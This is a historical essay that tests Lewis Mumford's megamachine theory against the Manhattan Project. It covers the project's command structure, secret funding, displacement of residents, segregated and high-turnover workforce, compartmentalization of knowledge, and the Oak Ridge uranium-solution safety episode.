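# The Manhattan Project, space programs and the military-industrial complex as modern megamachines

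## Mumford's claim that the pyramid builders' organization returned

The American writer Lewis Mumford used the word "megamachine" for a large body of people organized under central command to work as the parts of one machine. He held that kings in Egypt and Mesopotamia assembled the first megamachines about five thousand years ago to build pyramids and cities and to fight wars. He also held that modern governments had reassembled the megamachine, and that it had produced nuclear weapons, long-range missiles and spacecraft. Much of this second claim can be checked, because the events are recent enough to have archives and living witnesses.

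Mumford (1895–1990) wrote about thirty books on architecture, cities, literature and technology. Blake's obituary *Lewis Mumford* (1991) describes how his views changed. In the 1920s and 1930s, Mumford hoped that new industry and social science would serve a shared civic life. By the late 1940s, after totalitarianism and Hiroshima, he thought people's confidence in industrial technology and large institutions was the chief obstacle to that life. His son Geddes had died on the Italian front in 1944. As Loeb recounts in *From Megatechnic Bribe to Megatechnic Blackmail*, a study of the megamachine idea, Mumford came to dismiss his own *Technics and Civilization* (1934) as "something of a museum piece" because he had assumed in it that faith in the machine was weakening.

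Mumford developed his new view in three main texts. The earliest, the short essay *Authoritarian and Democratic Technics* (Mumford, 1964), sorts technology by who directs it. Democratic technics is small in scale, and the craftsman or farmer who uses it directs it, even when it includes machines. Authoritarian technics is large and centralized, and puts the system before the people in it. Mumford thought democratic technics was weak but durable, and authoritarian technics immensely powerful but unstable. He dated authoritarian technics to the fourth millennium BC and wrote that it "has come back today". He called the inventors of nuclear bombs, space rockets and computers "the pyramid builders of our own age".

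In *The First Megamachine* (1966), Mumford named the ancient organization the "megamachine" and analyzed its parts. His longest text on the subject, *The Pentagon of Power* (1970), extends the analysis to the atomic bomb and the Cold War. It is the second volume of *The Myth of the Machine*, his work on the history of technology.

### Why he called it a machine

Mumford meant the word "machine" literally. He took his definition, "more or less" as he put it, from Franz Reuleaux, the German engineer who helped found the modern study of mechanisms and whose *The Kinematics of Machinery* appeared in English in 1876. The engineering text *Machines and the Control of Work* reproduces Reuleaux's wording, which defines a machine as a "combination of resistant bodies" arranged to compel the mechanical forces of nature to do work, with "certain determinate motions". Mumford defined it as "a combination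 of resistant parts, each specialized in function, operating under human control", which transmits motion and performs work.

Mumford's definition is close to Reuleaux's, but it adds specialization and human control and leaves out the determinate motions. In a train of gears, the shape of the teeth allows only one movement. A man hauling a sledge can drop the rope, and if he moves in only one way, it is because of an order, a habit, a belief or a whip. Mumford knew this, and said that the human components had to be "reduced to their bare mechanical elements" before the description fitted. So a labor gang is a machine in Reuleaux's sense to the extent that its members obey, which has to be checked in each case.

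He also gave the machine a power rating. The force that built the Great Pyramid was, he wrote, a machine of 100,000 manpower, or roughly 10,000 horsepower. The division is simple:

10,000 horsepower ÷ 100,000 workers = 0.1 horsepower per worker

One horsepower is 746 watts, so each worker supplies about 75 watts, which is near what a fit adult can sustain through a working day. The whole workforce supplies about 7.5 megawatts. The number of workers is much less certain than the output of each one. Carroll (1999), in the online essay *ae fragments/mumford*, quotes a range of 25,000 to 100,000 workers and a minimum of 2,500 horsepower from the first volume of Mumford's work. At the low end, each worker still supplies a tenth of a horsepower, so the total may be only a quarter as large.

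Either number assumes that everyone pulls at once. A hundred thousand farmers working in their own fields would also produce 10,000 horsepower without building a pyramid. On Mumford's account, the king's contribution was to direct all that effort at a single project, which horsepower doesn't measure.

Mumford's better evidence is the building itself. The Great Pyramid is 755 feet square at the base and rose to 481 feet. Its sides differ in length by less than eight inches, and the rock bed under it is out of level by little more than half an inch. The slab over the burial chamber weighs fifty tons. The builders had sledges, ramps and levers, but by Mumford's account no wheel, pulley or screw, and they got from the first small stepped pyramid to this one in about three hundred years. Mumford concluded that only a precise machine could have done it. Such precision does seem to imply a disciplined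 organization. His further claim that the workers were "unmoved by any internal impulse" is weaker. Mumford himself reports that the gangs painted their names on the blocks in red ochre, and that one called itself "Vigorous Gang". He used the inscriptions to show that the gang leaders could read orders, but they look at least as much like signs of team pride.

### The parts

The king stood at the top, gave the original command, demanded complete obedience and punished refusal with torture, mutilation or death. Mumford (1967), in *The Myth of the Machine (Vol. I)*, argued that concentrating so much labor required the awed submission of the whole community as well as terror, and that this submission came from the king's standing as a god or a god's agent. Mumford compared the joining of sacred and worldly power to a nuclear reaction.

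The priesthood supplied knowledge, including the calendar, observation of the stars, record-keeping and the reading of omens. Mumford argued that this knowledge had to stay secret because if everyone could see the sources and the method of interpretation, the experts could not hide their errors and nobody would believe them infallible. In his account, secrecy protects the people who hold the knowledge from the people who obey them, whereas the usual explanation is that it protects against enemies. After the fall of the Old Kingdom, an Egyptian complained that the secrets of the temple lay bare, which Mumford read as a complaint about the release of classified information.

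The bureaucracy came next, and Mumford called it a transmission gear. Scribes, messengers, stewards and gang bosses carried orders from the palace to the work site and collected the taxes that fed everyone there. He wrote that a classic bureaucracy "originates nothing" and passes orders down unaltered, except where there is corruption. He thought this also explained the size of royal projects: no bureaucracy could govern a thousand small workshops, each with its own customs and pride, so kings limited their control to large collective works.

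Mumford cited an inscription from about 2375 BC as evidence that such officials existed. In it, a career official leads an army whose troops march under counts, seal-bearers, governors, mayors and chief prophets. Mumford saw a division of labor in that list, but it could also describe a coalition in which local notables each brought the men of the towns they ruled. The modern programs raise the same doubt about who was directing whom.

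The orders set in motion the labor army and the military army. Mumford treated them as one device with two uses, mass construction and mass destruction, and supposed that the military army probably came first. He counted the bureaucracy as a third machine and called the whole a megamachine. The New Republic's review *Mind Over Matter* quotes a passage from the 1967 volume in which the ideal recruit would be a celibate, "detached from family responsibilities, communal institutions, and ordinary human affections".

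The ancient megamachine was vulnerable because only belief and people's willingness to accept commands held it together. When a king died or lost his authority, it fell apart like a beaten army. Mumford thought this was also why archaeologists had missed it, since it left behind buildings but no remains of its own. The "myth of the machine" did survive, which was the idea that such a system is irresistible and benefits anyone who doesn't oppose it.

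### What the modern version changed

The Manhattan Project was the United States' wartime program to build an atomic bomb, with uranium plants at Oak Ridge in Tennessee, plutonium production at Hanford in Washington State and a design laboratory at Los Alamos in New Mexico. By 1944 it employed 129,000 people, according to The Nation's *Mythologizing the Bomb*. The Soviet bomb program, overseen by the secret-police chief Lavrenti Beria, tested its first weapon in August 1949. Both countries went on to build missiles that could carry nuclear warheads between continents. One was the American Atlas, which strategy+business' review of Thomas P. Hughes's *Rescuing Prometheus* covers as one of the giant postwar projects. The Apollo program of NASA, the American civilian space agency, landed astronauts on the Moon six times between 1969 and 1972. The military-industrial complex means the armed forces,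 their suppliers and the politicians who fund them, seen as a group with a shared interest in military spending. President Dwight Eisenhower made the phrase famous in his farewell address of January 1961.

In the 1970 book, Mumford put the wartime American President in the place of the king and a "secret enclave of scientists" in the place of the priesthood, with a much larger bureaucracy, military and industry around them. Reactors, rockets and underground command centers replaced the pyramids. He thought the waste had returned too. The economist John Maynard Keynes had written of pyramid-building as a way to occupy surplus labor, and Mumford called rocket-building "our modern equivalent". In the 1967 volume, he cited the poor provincial graves of the pyramid age as a sign that the royal court had drained Egypt of talent, and he expected future historians to write much the same about the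 states that were sending men into space.

Mumford gave several answers, however, to the question of who commands the megamachine. In the passage on the war, the President is king. The 1964 essay has no king, and the center of authority is "the system itself, invisible but omnipresent", which traps even the managers and scientists who run it. Loeb shows that elsewhere in the 1970 book the new divine king is the "Central Computer". Mumford may have meant these as stages, with a person in charge in the 1940s, an impersonal system by the 1960s and a computer at some later date. But if under his theory a program has a king whether or not anybody gives the orders, no program could show the theory to be wrong. This is one reason for the objection that the concept explains too much. The New York Review of Books made a related complaint in its review of *The Pentagon of Power*, that much of the argument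 persuades mainly readers who already believe it.

A second change was that the modern system relied less on punishment, which had largely sustained the ancient one. Mumford wrote that it had "partly" overcome the need for open coercion by offering rewards, or seeming rewards, but he did not think this was true everywhere. In the Soviet Union under Stalin he saw the old model with its old defects: terror, the enslavement of the working population, and the suppression of free travel, free association and free access to knowledge.

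Mumford called the exchange in the richer countries the magnificent bribe. As he described it in 1964, each person may claim food, housing, transport, medical care, entertainment and education in quantities that even a privileged minority had hardly ever had before. In return, people must ask for nothing that the system does not provide, and must take what it does provide in the amounts the system requires. He granted that the goods were real and many of them admirable, and even that the bargain honored one democratic principle, that everyone should share in what a society produces. But he objected that it sacrificed the others, because a person who accepts can choose among many goods but can no longer choose to live some other way.

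Wages are also an exchange of obedience for goods, but most people who take a job don't give up governing themselves. Mumford's idea of a bribe is useful only if it means more than this exchange, and he was not very precise about how a bribe differs from a wage.

The last large change is automation. The old megamachine depended on people, whom Mumford called "resistant, sometimes actively disobedient servomechanisms" (devices that adjust themselves to follow commands). He argued that machines and automatic control had removed this weakness because a machine has no purposes of its own that might conflict with the system's. By 1970, in Loeb's reading, Mumford regarded the human parts as superfluous.

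His own examples do not fully support this. The 1964 essay ends with the astronaut John Glenn, whose automatic controls malfunctioned in flight and who, by Mumford's account, saved his life by taking over. In the later book, Mumford pointed to the computer trouble during the Apollo 11 landing as a sign that people overrated computers. Both episodes support his defense of human judgment, but they also show that the most advanced machinery of the 1960s still relied on a person who could depart from the program. The Manhattan Project had needed a workforce larger than his highest figure for the pyramid. The programs he wrote about therefore still depended on how their human parts behaved.

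The modern megamachine also needed a replacement for the sacred awe that once held its parts together, and Mumford thought the constant threat of war provided it. He considered war the ideal condition for assembling a megamachine, and a persistent threat of war "the surest way" to keep its half-independent components working as a unit. By that reasoning, the Cold War was useful to the system regardless of what the two sides were disputing.

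### Six features that evidence can confirm or refute

Mumford's texts yield six features that a given program can have fully, partly or not at all, though he never listed them as tests.

1. Single command. One office sets the goal, and its orders arrive at the bottom much as they left the top. To keep the idea from winning automatically, the office has to be one that somebody can name. The evidence against would be agencies, armed services, firms and legislators bargaining over what to build, and changing it as they go.

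2. A monopoly of secret knowledge. A few people know what the work is for and how it fits together, and the rest know only their own tasks. Keeping secrets from a foreign enemy is not enough to meet this test, since nearly every army does it. Mumford's priesthood hid its errors from its own side. It counts against him if people inside the program could learn its purpose and argue with its experts, or if outsiders could check the experts' work.

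3. Workers as replaceable parts. Managers fit people to narrow tasks, exchange one for another without loss, and can count on their staying put. Quitting, striking and holding out for better terms all tell against it. So does a project that would stall without particular individuals.

4. Autonomy traded for goods. There must be evidence of both halves of the trade. Comfortable housing near a weapons plant shows nothing by itself; the residents must also have given up some definite freedom or power of decision, and the comfort must be part of the reason they did.

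5. Nobody answerable for the product. Mumford wrote that strategic planners contemplated a hundred million deaths in a day with less aversion than they would feel at killing bedbugs, and that in the new system no visible person issues commands whom anyone could confront or defy. The feature is present where each participant can truthfully say that the decision lay elsewhere. Where people took responsibility, refused to go on, or had to account for themselves to someone with the power to stop them, it is absent.

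6. Growth without regard to purpose. The megamachine, in a line that Carroll quotes from the 1970 volume, "has no built-in method of controlling its growth", and Mumford backed the charge with figures for American atomic and military spending. A program that expands after its reason has lapsed supports him. One that shrinks or closes once it has met its goal, or once a legislature stops paying, does not.

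Mumford expected to find these features together because in his model each part needs the others. The king cannot act without the priests' knowledge, and the armies cannot eat without the officials who collect the grain. A program with strict secrecy but no single command, or with a single command over workers who were free to come and go, would not be a megamachine, even if it had some of the features that worried Mumford.

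Mumford called his 1964 essay "not a prediction of what will happen, but a warning against what may happen", and six years later he still described the computer-run society he feared as "possible" but "not determined". Loeb reports that Mumford compared himself to the prophet Jonah and said he would die happy if his tombstone called him an absolute fool whose disasters had never come to pass. A canceled program or a successful revolt would not refute this warning, because a warning can succeed by helping to prevent what it describes. But Mumford also claimed that the pyramid builders' organization had already returned, in programs that were running as he wrote or had finished some years before, and that claim can be judged true or false.

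## How the Manhattan Project assembled its command, money and workers

In October 1939, President Franklin Roosevelt learned of a letter in which Albert Einstein warned that uranium might make enormously powerful bombs and that Germany was probably working on them. Roosevelt set up a small committee, whose first outlay was $6,000 in February 1940. By August 1944, the American bomb program was spending $111 million a month. *The Manhattan Project* (Gosling, 1999), a short official history for the Department of Energy, traces how the program grew. This history bears on Mumford's idea of a single command, because the program ran for nearly three years before it had a commander.

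### From committees to a general

Vannevar Bush, an engineer who ran the Carnegie Institution, a private research body in Washington, gave the project its first real organization. In June 1940, in a meeting of less than ten minutes, Roosevelt approved his plan for a National Defense Research Committee led by Bush himself. It absorbed the uranium committee and dropped its military members. A year later, Bush became head of a larger Office of Scientific Research and Development and reported directly to the President. University physicists were still doing most of the work, and the experts who conducted two reviews in 1941 could not promise him a bomb any time soon. A British report that July was much more definite, estimating that a bomb small enough for existing aircraft could be made in about two years with ten kilograms of uranium-235, the rare form of uranium that splits most readily.

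Bush took the British findings to Roosevelt in October 1941. Roosevelt let him find out whether a bomb was feasible and what it would cost, but kept the decision on production for himself. Major policy questions went to a group of five: Bush, Harvard president James Conant, Vice President Henry Wallace, Secretary of War Henry Stimson and Army chief of staff George Marshall.

In May 1942, Bush's section leaders had to choose among four ways of making bomb material. Three separated uranium-235 from ordinary uranium, and the fourth used a reactor to turn ordinary uranium into plutonium. The scientists could not tell which was best, so they recommended pursuing all four. Bush arranged for the Army Corps of Engineers to build the factories this required. The proposed budget for 1943 allotted about $54 million to the Army and left about $30 million with the scientists for research and pilot plants.

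The Army unit took the name Manhattan Engineer District because its first headquarters were in New York. Its first head, Colonel James Marshall, put off buying a good site in Tennessee pending further study. On September 17, 1942, the Army placed Leslie Groves, an engineer who had worked on the Pentagon, over Marshall. Within two days, Groves had moved to acquire the Tennessee land and secured a higher priority rating for materials.

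The project later gained priority in recruiting workers too, according to the personnel volume of the Manhattan District's own history. Government employment offices sent applicants to the project before offering them any other job. Where skilled workers were scarce, the War Manpower Commission, the agency that controlled civilian hiring, released them to the project over the protests of employers who had urgent war work of their own. When Los Alamos needed 190 more machinists and toolmakers in late 1944, teams of an Army officer, a recruiter and a security agent found them within a month. The District also kept some control over soldiers who transferred out, tracking them so that the Army would not post them anywhere the enemy might capture them.

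Groves had to persuade private firms to take part. He wanted DuPont, the chemical company, to build and run the plutonium plants, and he appealed to its managers' patriotism. They told him that mass production by 1945 was possible at best, and unlikely, but they eventually took the work. At Oak Ridge, Tennessee Eastman, a Kodak subsidiary, and Carbide and Carbon Chemicals ran major plants. The companies brought in managers from their other operations and followed their usual pay policies within government limits. Groves therefore managed most of the workers through ordinary American corporations under contract.

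The project's leaders also reached their decisions through argument. In November 1942, the Military Policy Committee, a small body with Army, Navy and civilian members, canceled one separation method on the advice of Groves and Conant and moved the others straight to full-scale plants. A review committee, most of whose members came from DuPont, then recommended a much smaller plant for one of the remaining methods. Conant objected, and the two sides compromised. Groves drafted the resulting report, Bush sent it to the White House, and Roosevelt approved it on December 28, 1942.

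Gosling judges that no single decision created the project. In Mumford's account, the king gave the original command, whereas Roosevelt agreed to a plan that scientists had been pressing on him for three years and a general had written up. But by then one office was in charge of carrying out the plan, and Groves held it for the rest of the war.

### Money that Congress did not see

Officials first paid for the bomb with funds that Congress had given the Corps of Engineers for other purposes. By 1944 they needed more than those funds could cover. In Statecraft's *How to Hide the Manhattan Project*, the New York Times reporter Catie Edmondson describes how they then asked a handful of congressional leaders to approve $800 million and keep the matter quiet. The money went into a military spending bill under the heading "expediting production", and only seven or eight members of Congress knew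 what it was for. One senator was invited to the briefing by telephone an hour beforehand and told not to let even his staff know where he was going. Edmondson read the floor debates in both chambers and found nobody who asked about the item.

A year later, Robert Patterson, the Under Secretary of War, who supervised part of the project's money, warned Stimson of "growing restlessness and impatience" in *Memorandum for the Secretary of War* (Patterson, 1945). Members of Congress could find out nothing officially about a project with 120,000 employees. The War Department had already refused to let a Senate committee under Harry Truman visit Hanford, and Albert Engel, a Michigan Republican on the House subcommittee for Army spending, was threatening to demand an investigation. Patterson told Engel and two colleagues that he did not know the nature of the project. He proposed to show Engel a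 rough breakdown of what land, roads and housing had cost, which he thought would satisfy the congressman "for the time being". Engel eventually toured Oak Ridge as well. Roosevelt had approved the visit but died before it took place, so Truman, by then President, had to approve it again.

Gosling calls secrecy a blessing in disguise for Groves, since it let him make decisions with little regard for ordinary politics as long as the White House backed him. That seems right, and it qualifies the case for single command, because most of the legislators who would normally have bargained over the program did not know what it was. One persistent congressman could win concessions by threatening to ask questions publicly, so the command probably could not have relied on secrecy for many more years.

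Below Wellerstein's *How many people worked on the Manhattan Project?* (2013), an article by a historian of nuclear secrecy, Stan Norris reproduces the project's monthly spending from Hewlett and Anderson's official history, *The New World*. The yearly totals are:

| Year | Spending ($ millions) | Running total ($ millions) |
|---|---|---|
| 1942 (from August) | 16 | 16 |
| 1943 | 345 | 361 |
| 1944 | 939 | 1,300 |
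| 1945 | 610 | 1,910 |
| 1946 | 281 | 2,191 |

Spending peaked in August 1944, at $111.4 million for the month. In these accounts, the total comes to about $1.75 billion through August 1945 and reaches $2.2 billion only at the end of 1946, though Gosling gives the latter figure as the cost by the end of the war. Wellerstein puts American spending on the whole war at about $300 billion, so the bomb took roughly 0.6 percent of that through August 1945, or 0.7 percent with 1946 included. That was a great deal for one weapon, but it did not drain the country as Mumford thought the pyramids had drained Egypt.

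### Clearing the land

The people who lived on the sites had the least choice. At Oak Ridge, about 3,000 had to leave some 59,000 acres. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Civilian Displacement* (2017), officials began posting notices on doors in November 1942 and gave families a few weeks to leave. One family had to abandon its crops because the authorities feared someone might hide among the hay bales. Another owner got $850 for a 60-acre farm that would have been worth $2,040 at the national average of $34 an acre, though land on those ridges may well have sold for less. Some of the evicted later took jobs at the plants.

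Evictions at Hanford began in March 1943 and displaced about 2,000 people, most on thirty days' notice. The government then used prisoners to pick the fruit the farmers had left on the trees, according to Schroeder's *Displacement at Hanford*. Many owners sued, and courts often doubled their compensation. The Wanapum, who had lived in the valley for thousands of years and had never signed a treaty, got permission to fish near White Bluffs in 1943 but lost it two years later. The fences also shut out the Yakama, Umatilla and Nez Perce. The treaties of 1855 had reserved tribes' access to their customary places for fish, game and plants, according to the National Park Service's *Tribal Nations*. The government later acknowledged that it had paid Hispanic homesteaders at Los Alamos less than other owners and that the homesteaders had had no lawyers, according to the National Park Service's *Hispanic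 Homesteaders and the Los Alamos National Laboratory*.

The courts raised the price of the land but did not stop the government from taking it. The project's command was probably more complete in taking land than in anything else it did, and the people subject to that command did not work for the project. Mumford's model does not account for people whom the builders wanted only to remove.

### Who got which job

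Wellerstein takes his employment figures from the District's personnel volume. The contractors employed 125,310 people at the peak in June 1944, close to The Nation's figure of 129,000. By the end of 1946, they had made about 610,000 hires, and more than 560,000 people had left. Wellerstein estimates that roughly 485,000 people had worked on the bomb by August 1945. He assumes that the contractors replaced about 17 percent of the workforce every month, the rate that best reproduces the total number of hires. Some of those hires were probably returning workers, so the true number of individuals may be lower.

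Race limited which of these jobs a person could hold. The National Park Service's *African Americans at Los Alamos and Oak Ridge* (2019) identifies about nineteen Black scientists and technicians at the project's main sites, but at Oak Ridge and Hanford, Black workers could get only laboring jobs. A 1941 presidential order prohibited discrimination in defense employment, and federal law overrode Tennessee's segregation laws at Oak Ridge, but the government still chose strict segregation there. Enoc Waters, who reported for the *Chicago Defender*, a Black newspaper, found it harsher than what was customary in nearby Knoxville.

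The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *African Americans and the Manhattan Project* (2016) describes how Black workers at Oak Ridge lived in cramped huts. The women's huts stood in a fenced area known as the Pen, where guards enforced a ten o'clock curfew. Married couples could not live together. The Army had planned a village of proper houses for Black residents, but gave it to white families when the town grew larger than expected. Pay started at 58 cents an hour, usually more than a Black laborer could earn elsewhere in the South. About 15,000 Black workers came to the Hanford area, where officials kept their share of the workforce between 10 and 20 percent. They slept in segregated barracks but ate in mixed mess halls. One waitress called the place the "Mississippi of the North", while a construction worker remembered little racism.

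Segregation fits Mumford's argument awkwardly because it wasted labor. The project badly needed skilled workers and took them from other war plants, yet it kept Black workers out of skilled jobs and capped the number it would hire at Hanford. Managers who saw workers purely as parts would presumably have used everyone they could get. But the Pen's residents came closer than anyone else at the American sites to Mumford's ideal recruit, detached from family and community.

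### The workers who left

If workers were replaceable parts in Mumford's full sense, managers should have been able to count on their staying put. In fact the average monthly turnover was 20 percent in construction at Hanford, 17 percent in construction at Oak Ridge and 6.6 percent in the operation of the Oak Ridge plants. Take a site with 40,000 workers and a rate of 20 percent:

40,000 × 0.20 = 8,000 departures a month

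If 20 percent of a workforce of 40,000 leaves each month, managers must hire 8,000 people a month, or 96,000 a year, to keep it the same size. If everyone is equally likely to leave, only about 7 percent of the original workers remain after twelve months. At the rate for Oak Ridge operations, 44 percent remain. Hanford's hiring reached a comparable scale, with more than 9,000 people taken on in the month to December 20, 1943, although its workforce was also still growing.

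Most of those who left did so by choice. In Hanford construction, three people resigned for every one dismissed; the ratio was two to one in Oak Ridge construction and 1.3 to one in Oak Ridge operations. Wellerstein reports the reasons that people gave for resigning at Hanford:

- illness, 26 percent
- moving to another location, 19 percent
- another job, 14 percent
- poor working conditions, 13 percent
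- illness in the family, 13 percent
- poor living conditions, 7 percent
- the draft or enlistment, 6 percent
- wages, 2 percent

These answers may not always give the real reason a worker left. Employers refused a "certificate of availability" to anyone who left while still needed, and without one a worker technically could not take another job for sixty days. Someone with a better offer may have found it easier to plead illness. Robert Bubenzer, a supervisor at Hanford, told an interviewer in 1986 that depression had been a big reason for leaving, and that living there was "almost like being in prison". Chronic absenteeism accounted for about three quarters of dismissals from Hanford construction, so many workers who did not quit were not turning up reliably.

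Collective protest was rarer. The Manhattan District counted 51 strikes and other stoppages on its construction sites through 1946, which took up about 0.1 percent of working time. In the operating plants, security rules kept unions weak. The District got the national labor board to postpone union elections, and its officials attended union meetings at Oak Ridge and reviewed some of the unions' correspondence. Workers with grievances could quit more easily than they could organize, but several thousand soldiers in technical jobs could do neither because they were under military law.

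Scientists had the strongest bargaining position. The District thought many of their salary demands unjustified but met them because the project could not succeed without the scientists. Managers had to find other inducements for laborers and craftsmen, so they built bowling alleys, dance floors and nursery schools, ran attendance contests, and persuaded local shops to stay open at night. From August 1943 they also interviewed departing workers and tried to persuade them to stay. According to *The Manhattan Project*, turnover at Hanford dropped substantially as pay, recreation and services improved.

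Working hours also mattered because federal wage controls limited how far contractors could raise hourly rates. In August 1943, DuPont cut the construction week at Hanford from 58 hours to 48, against Groves's advice, and steamfitters and electricians began leaving in greater numbers. In September, Groves ordered the company to raise the week to 54 hours. Turnover fell and recruitment rose because longer hours meant more take-home pay. Groves could give DuPont orders, but he had to give steamfitters a reason to stay, even though he considered one competent steamfitter as good as another.

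## Secrecy and divided knowledge in the bomb project

Under the rule of compartmentalization, each worker learned only what his or her task required. Groves had to give a steamfitter a reason to stay at Hanford, but he did not have to tell him what the pipes were for. This rule is the closest parallel in the American program to the monopoly of knowledge that Mumford attributed to the ancient priesthood.

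Scientists started the secrecy themselves. In 1939, physicists who had fled Europe asked their American colleagues to stop publishing on uranium fission. The Americans declined at first, but in April 1940 the National Research Council set up a committee that persuaded most of them, according to the National Counterintelligence Center's *Security and the Manhattan Project*, an official account. Bush's research committee adopted compartmentalization that summer, two years before the Army arrived. In March 1942, Roosevelt approved the next stage of the work on condition of "absolute secrecy". Wellerstein's *Documents from Restricted Data*, a selection of archival papers, explains that officials came to read this as an order to hide even the project's existence.

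### Who could know what

The Manhattan District's regulations allowed people information only if their jobs required it, and only as much as their jobs required. Bush's organization had applied such limits mainly to laboratories, but the Army applied them to almost everything. It divided up the plants' blueprints so that no one could work out the plants' purpose from a single set. It had suppliers make a device's parts in one place and assemble them in another, and it told plant managers to spread their orders for raw materials among several firms. At the electromagnetic plant in Oak Ridge, officials gave workers a plausible but false account of what they were making. William Wilcox, a chemist there, could refer to uranium only as "Tuballoy", under threat of imprisonment, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *William J. Wilcox, Jr.'s Interview (2006)*.

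Badge colors showed how much workers were allowed to know. According to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Security and Secrecy* (2014), construction workers and junior engineers generally wore red or blue badges, while leading scientists wore white ones and usually knew that the goal was an atomic bomb. Nobody could travel between sites without Groves's permission.

Laboratories exchanged information under written agreements. In June 1943, Groves negotiated one with Arthur Compton, who headed the reactor laboratory in Chicago, and J. Robert Oppenheimer, who directed Los Alamos. The two laboratories could share only data that would help the work at both. The agreement named the people who could share it and excluded whole subjects, including production reactors, weapons and timetables. On the most sensitive matters, Oppenheimer or a designated group leader had to go to Chicago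 in person. Anything the agreement did not cover needed special permission from Groves or the district engineer.

The rule was looser inside Los Alamos. Officials had put the laboratory on a remote mesa because they thought universities were too hard to control. According to the introduction to Serber's *The Los Alamos Primer* (1992), the published version of the lectures given to new staff on arrival, recruits agreed to live behind barbed wire for years and to go home only in dire emergencies. In return, they could talk to each other. Oppenheimer insisted on weekly colloquia, where anyone with a white badge could hear how the whole project was going and what had gone wrong. In his memorandum of June 21, 1943, he sought a compromise between the free exchange most of the scientists wanted and the strict division Groves wanted. Groves presumably tolerated the colloquia because those who attended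 had so few chances to talk to anyone else.

### The argument over speed

Groves called compartmentalization "the very heart of security", but he also thought it sped up the work by making people "stick to their knitting" when they might otherwise have followed their curiosity. Goldberg (1995), in *Groves and the Scientists*, points out that Groves saw the scientists' work as crucial but only one of many components the project needed. Compartmentalization probably did little harm to much of the other work, since knowing about plutonium would not have helped a welder at Hanford, for example, to weld better.

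Leo Szilard, the Hungarian-born physicist who had helped write Einstein's letter to Roosevelt, thought that dividing knowledge did the project enormous harm. In a memo to Compton, Szilard (1944) said he had asked four months earlier which metals could safely touch beryllium in a reactor cooled by a liquid alloy. The laboratory had nobody to spare for the question because its directives were to concentrate on water cooling. Szilard proposed that the directives govern perhaps 90 percent of the laboratory's effort and leave the rest free. He was complaining more about central direction than about secrecy, though Groves wanted both for the same reason. Groves may have been right in this instance, since the water-cooled Hanford reactors worked.

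After the war, Szilard told a congressional committee that without compartmentalization the country could have had the bomb eighteen months sooner. He said the people who held the two halves of the calculation were in different compartments, so nobody realized that factories could make enough uranium-235. The eighteen-month figure can't be reliably checked, but Bush's scientists were already recommending uranium-235 plants in May 1942, so any such delay must have come before Groves took charge. Szilard's papers also suggest this. In a draft letter from January 1942, he noted that neither he nor Enrico Fermi, who would build the first reactor that year, had clearance for all of the uranium work, and that Bush and Conant apparently could do nothing about it.

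Other scientists objected to the Army's version. The physicist Edward Condon left Los Alamos after a month, complaining of having to work "with three hands tied behind your back". Compton wanted more people exempted from the rule. British scientists who arrived in late 1942 thought the rule already made efficient work impossible, and they soon found that the Americans were using it as an excuse to withhold information from them. Yet James Franck, a German-born physicist at Chicago, conceded in September 1945 that the Army officers had needed to be unrelenting, even though this had wasted talent and time.

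The best evidence on speed comes from a roomful of punched-card machines at Los Alamos. Richard Feynman, then a young physicist, took over a group of soldiers who were using the machines to calculate how much energy the bomb would release. As Feynman recalled in *Los Alamos From Below*, a lecture he gave some thirty years later, nobody had told them what the numbers meant. Oppenheimer got permission from the security officers for Feynman to explain. The soldiers then began working nights, and invented better methods. They had solved three problems in nine months, and they now solved nine in three:

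3 problems ÷ 9 months = 0.33 a month

9 problems ÷ 3 months = 3 a month

That is nine times as fast, but not all of the speedup came from the explanation. The previous head of the group had stopped supervising anyone because he was so absorbed in playing with the machines, and the soldiers also learned to run two or three problems through the machines at once. Still, Feynman credited the soldiers with several of the improvements, and it's hard to see how they could have improved a calculation whose purpose they didn't know. Groves's argument seems to hold for tasks that someone else has fully specified, but it is much weaker for tasks where the worker has to notice something.

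### The uranium solution at Oak Ridge

At Oak Ridge, what the workers had to notice could have killed them. When a neutron splits a uranium-235 nucleus, the nucleus releases more neutrons, which can split others. Physicists describe the result with a ratio:

k = neutrons in one generation ÷ neutrons in the generation before

A chain reaction dies out if k, the average number of new fissions each fission causes, is below 1. It sustains itself at 1 and grows above 1. Adding more uranium raises k because a smaller share of the neutrons escapes through the surface before hitting something. Adding water also raises k, because hydrogen slows the neutrons and slow neutrons split uranium-235 much more readily. An amount of uranium that is harmless as dry metal can therefore start a chain reaction in solution. The burst of radiation could kill anyone nearby, though the solution would not explode like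 a bomb.

According to Feynman, Army officers had worked out that a bomb needed about 20 kilograms of uranium-235, and they concluded that there was no danger because the plant would never hold that much at once. They did not know that a much smaller amount is dangerous when dissolved in water. Feynman first put that amount at a tenth of the dry amount, then corrected himself to a hundredth. The American safety standard now limits uranium-235 in a water solution to about 0.76 kilograms, roughly one twenty-sixth of his figure for the bomb.

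Emilio Segrè, a physicist at Los Alamos, discovered the danger by accident on a visit to Oak Ridge. The staff there could not correctly measure how much uranium-235 was in their samples, and written instructions from Los Alamos had not helped, so Segrè insisted on going to see what they were doing. The Army objected that its policy was to keep Los Alamos information in one place, but eventually let him go. In the plant, he saw men wheeling a tank of green liquid, uranium nitrate in water. He asked whether they would handle the purified uranium the same way, and they said they would.

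Oppenheimer told Segrè to go through the whole plant and note where uranium would collect. Meanwhile, two groups at Los Alamos calculated how much uranium could safely be kept together. Robert Christy's group worked on solutions and Feynman's on dry powder in boxes. Christy was supposed to take the results to Oak Ridge but caught pneumonia, so Feynman went. He found the situation was worse than Segrè had reported. Segrè had noticed a large stack of boxes in one room but had missed another stack on the other side of the wall, which neutrons can pass through.

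The colonel in charge wanted Feynman to give the staff safety rules without explaining how neutrons worked. Feynman replied that people could not follow such rules unless they understood them. He then said, in words Oppenheimer had given him, that Los Alamos could not accept responsibility for the plant's safety unless the staff knew the reasons. The colonel asked for five minutes, stood at the window, and agreed.

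The simple remedies were to put cadmium, which absorbs neutrons, into the solutions and to keep the boxes farther apart. The staff also set up groups to do their own calculations, and engineers began redesigning the plant so that no single stuck valve could let uranium build up. When Feynman came back a few months later to check the plans, he could not read the symbols. He pointed at one and asked what would happen if that valve stuck, hoping that someone would tell him whether it was a valve. The engineers traced the pipes on the drawings and found a real fault.

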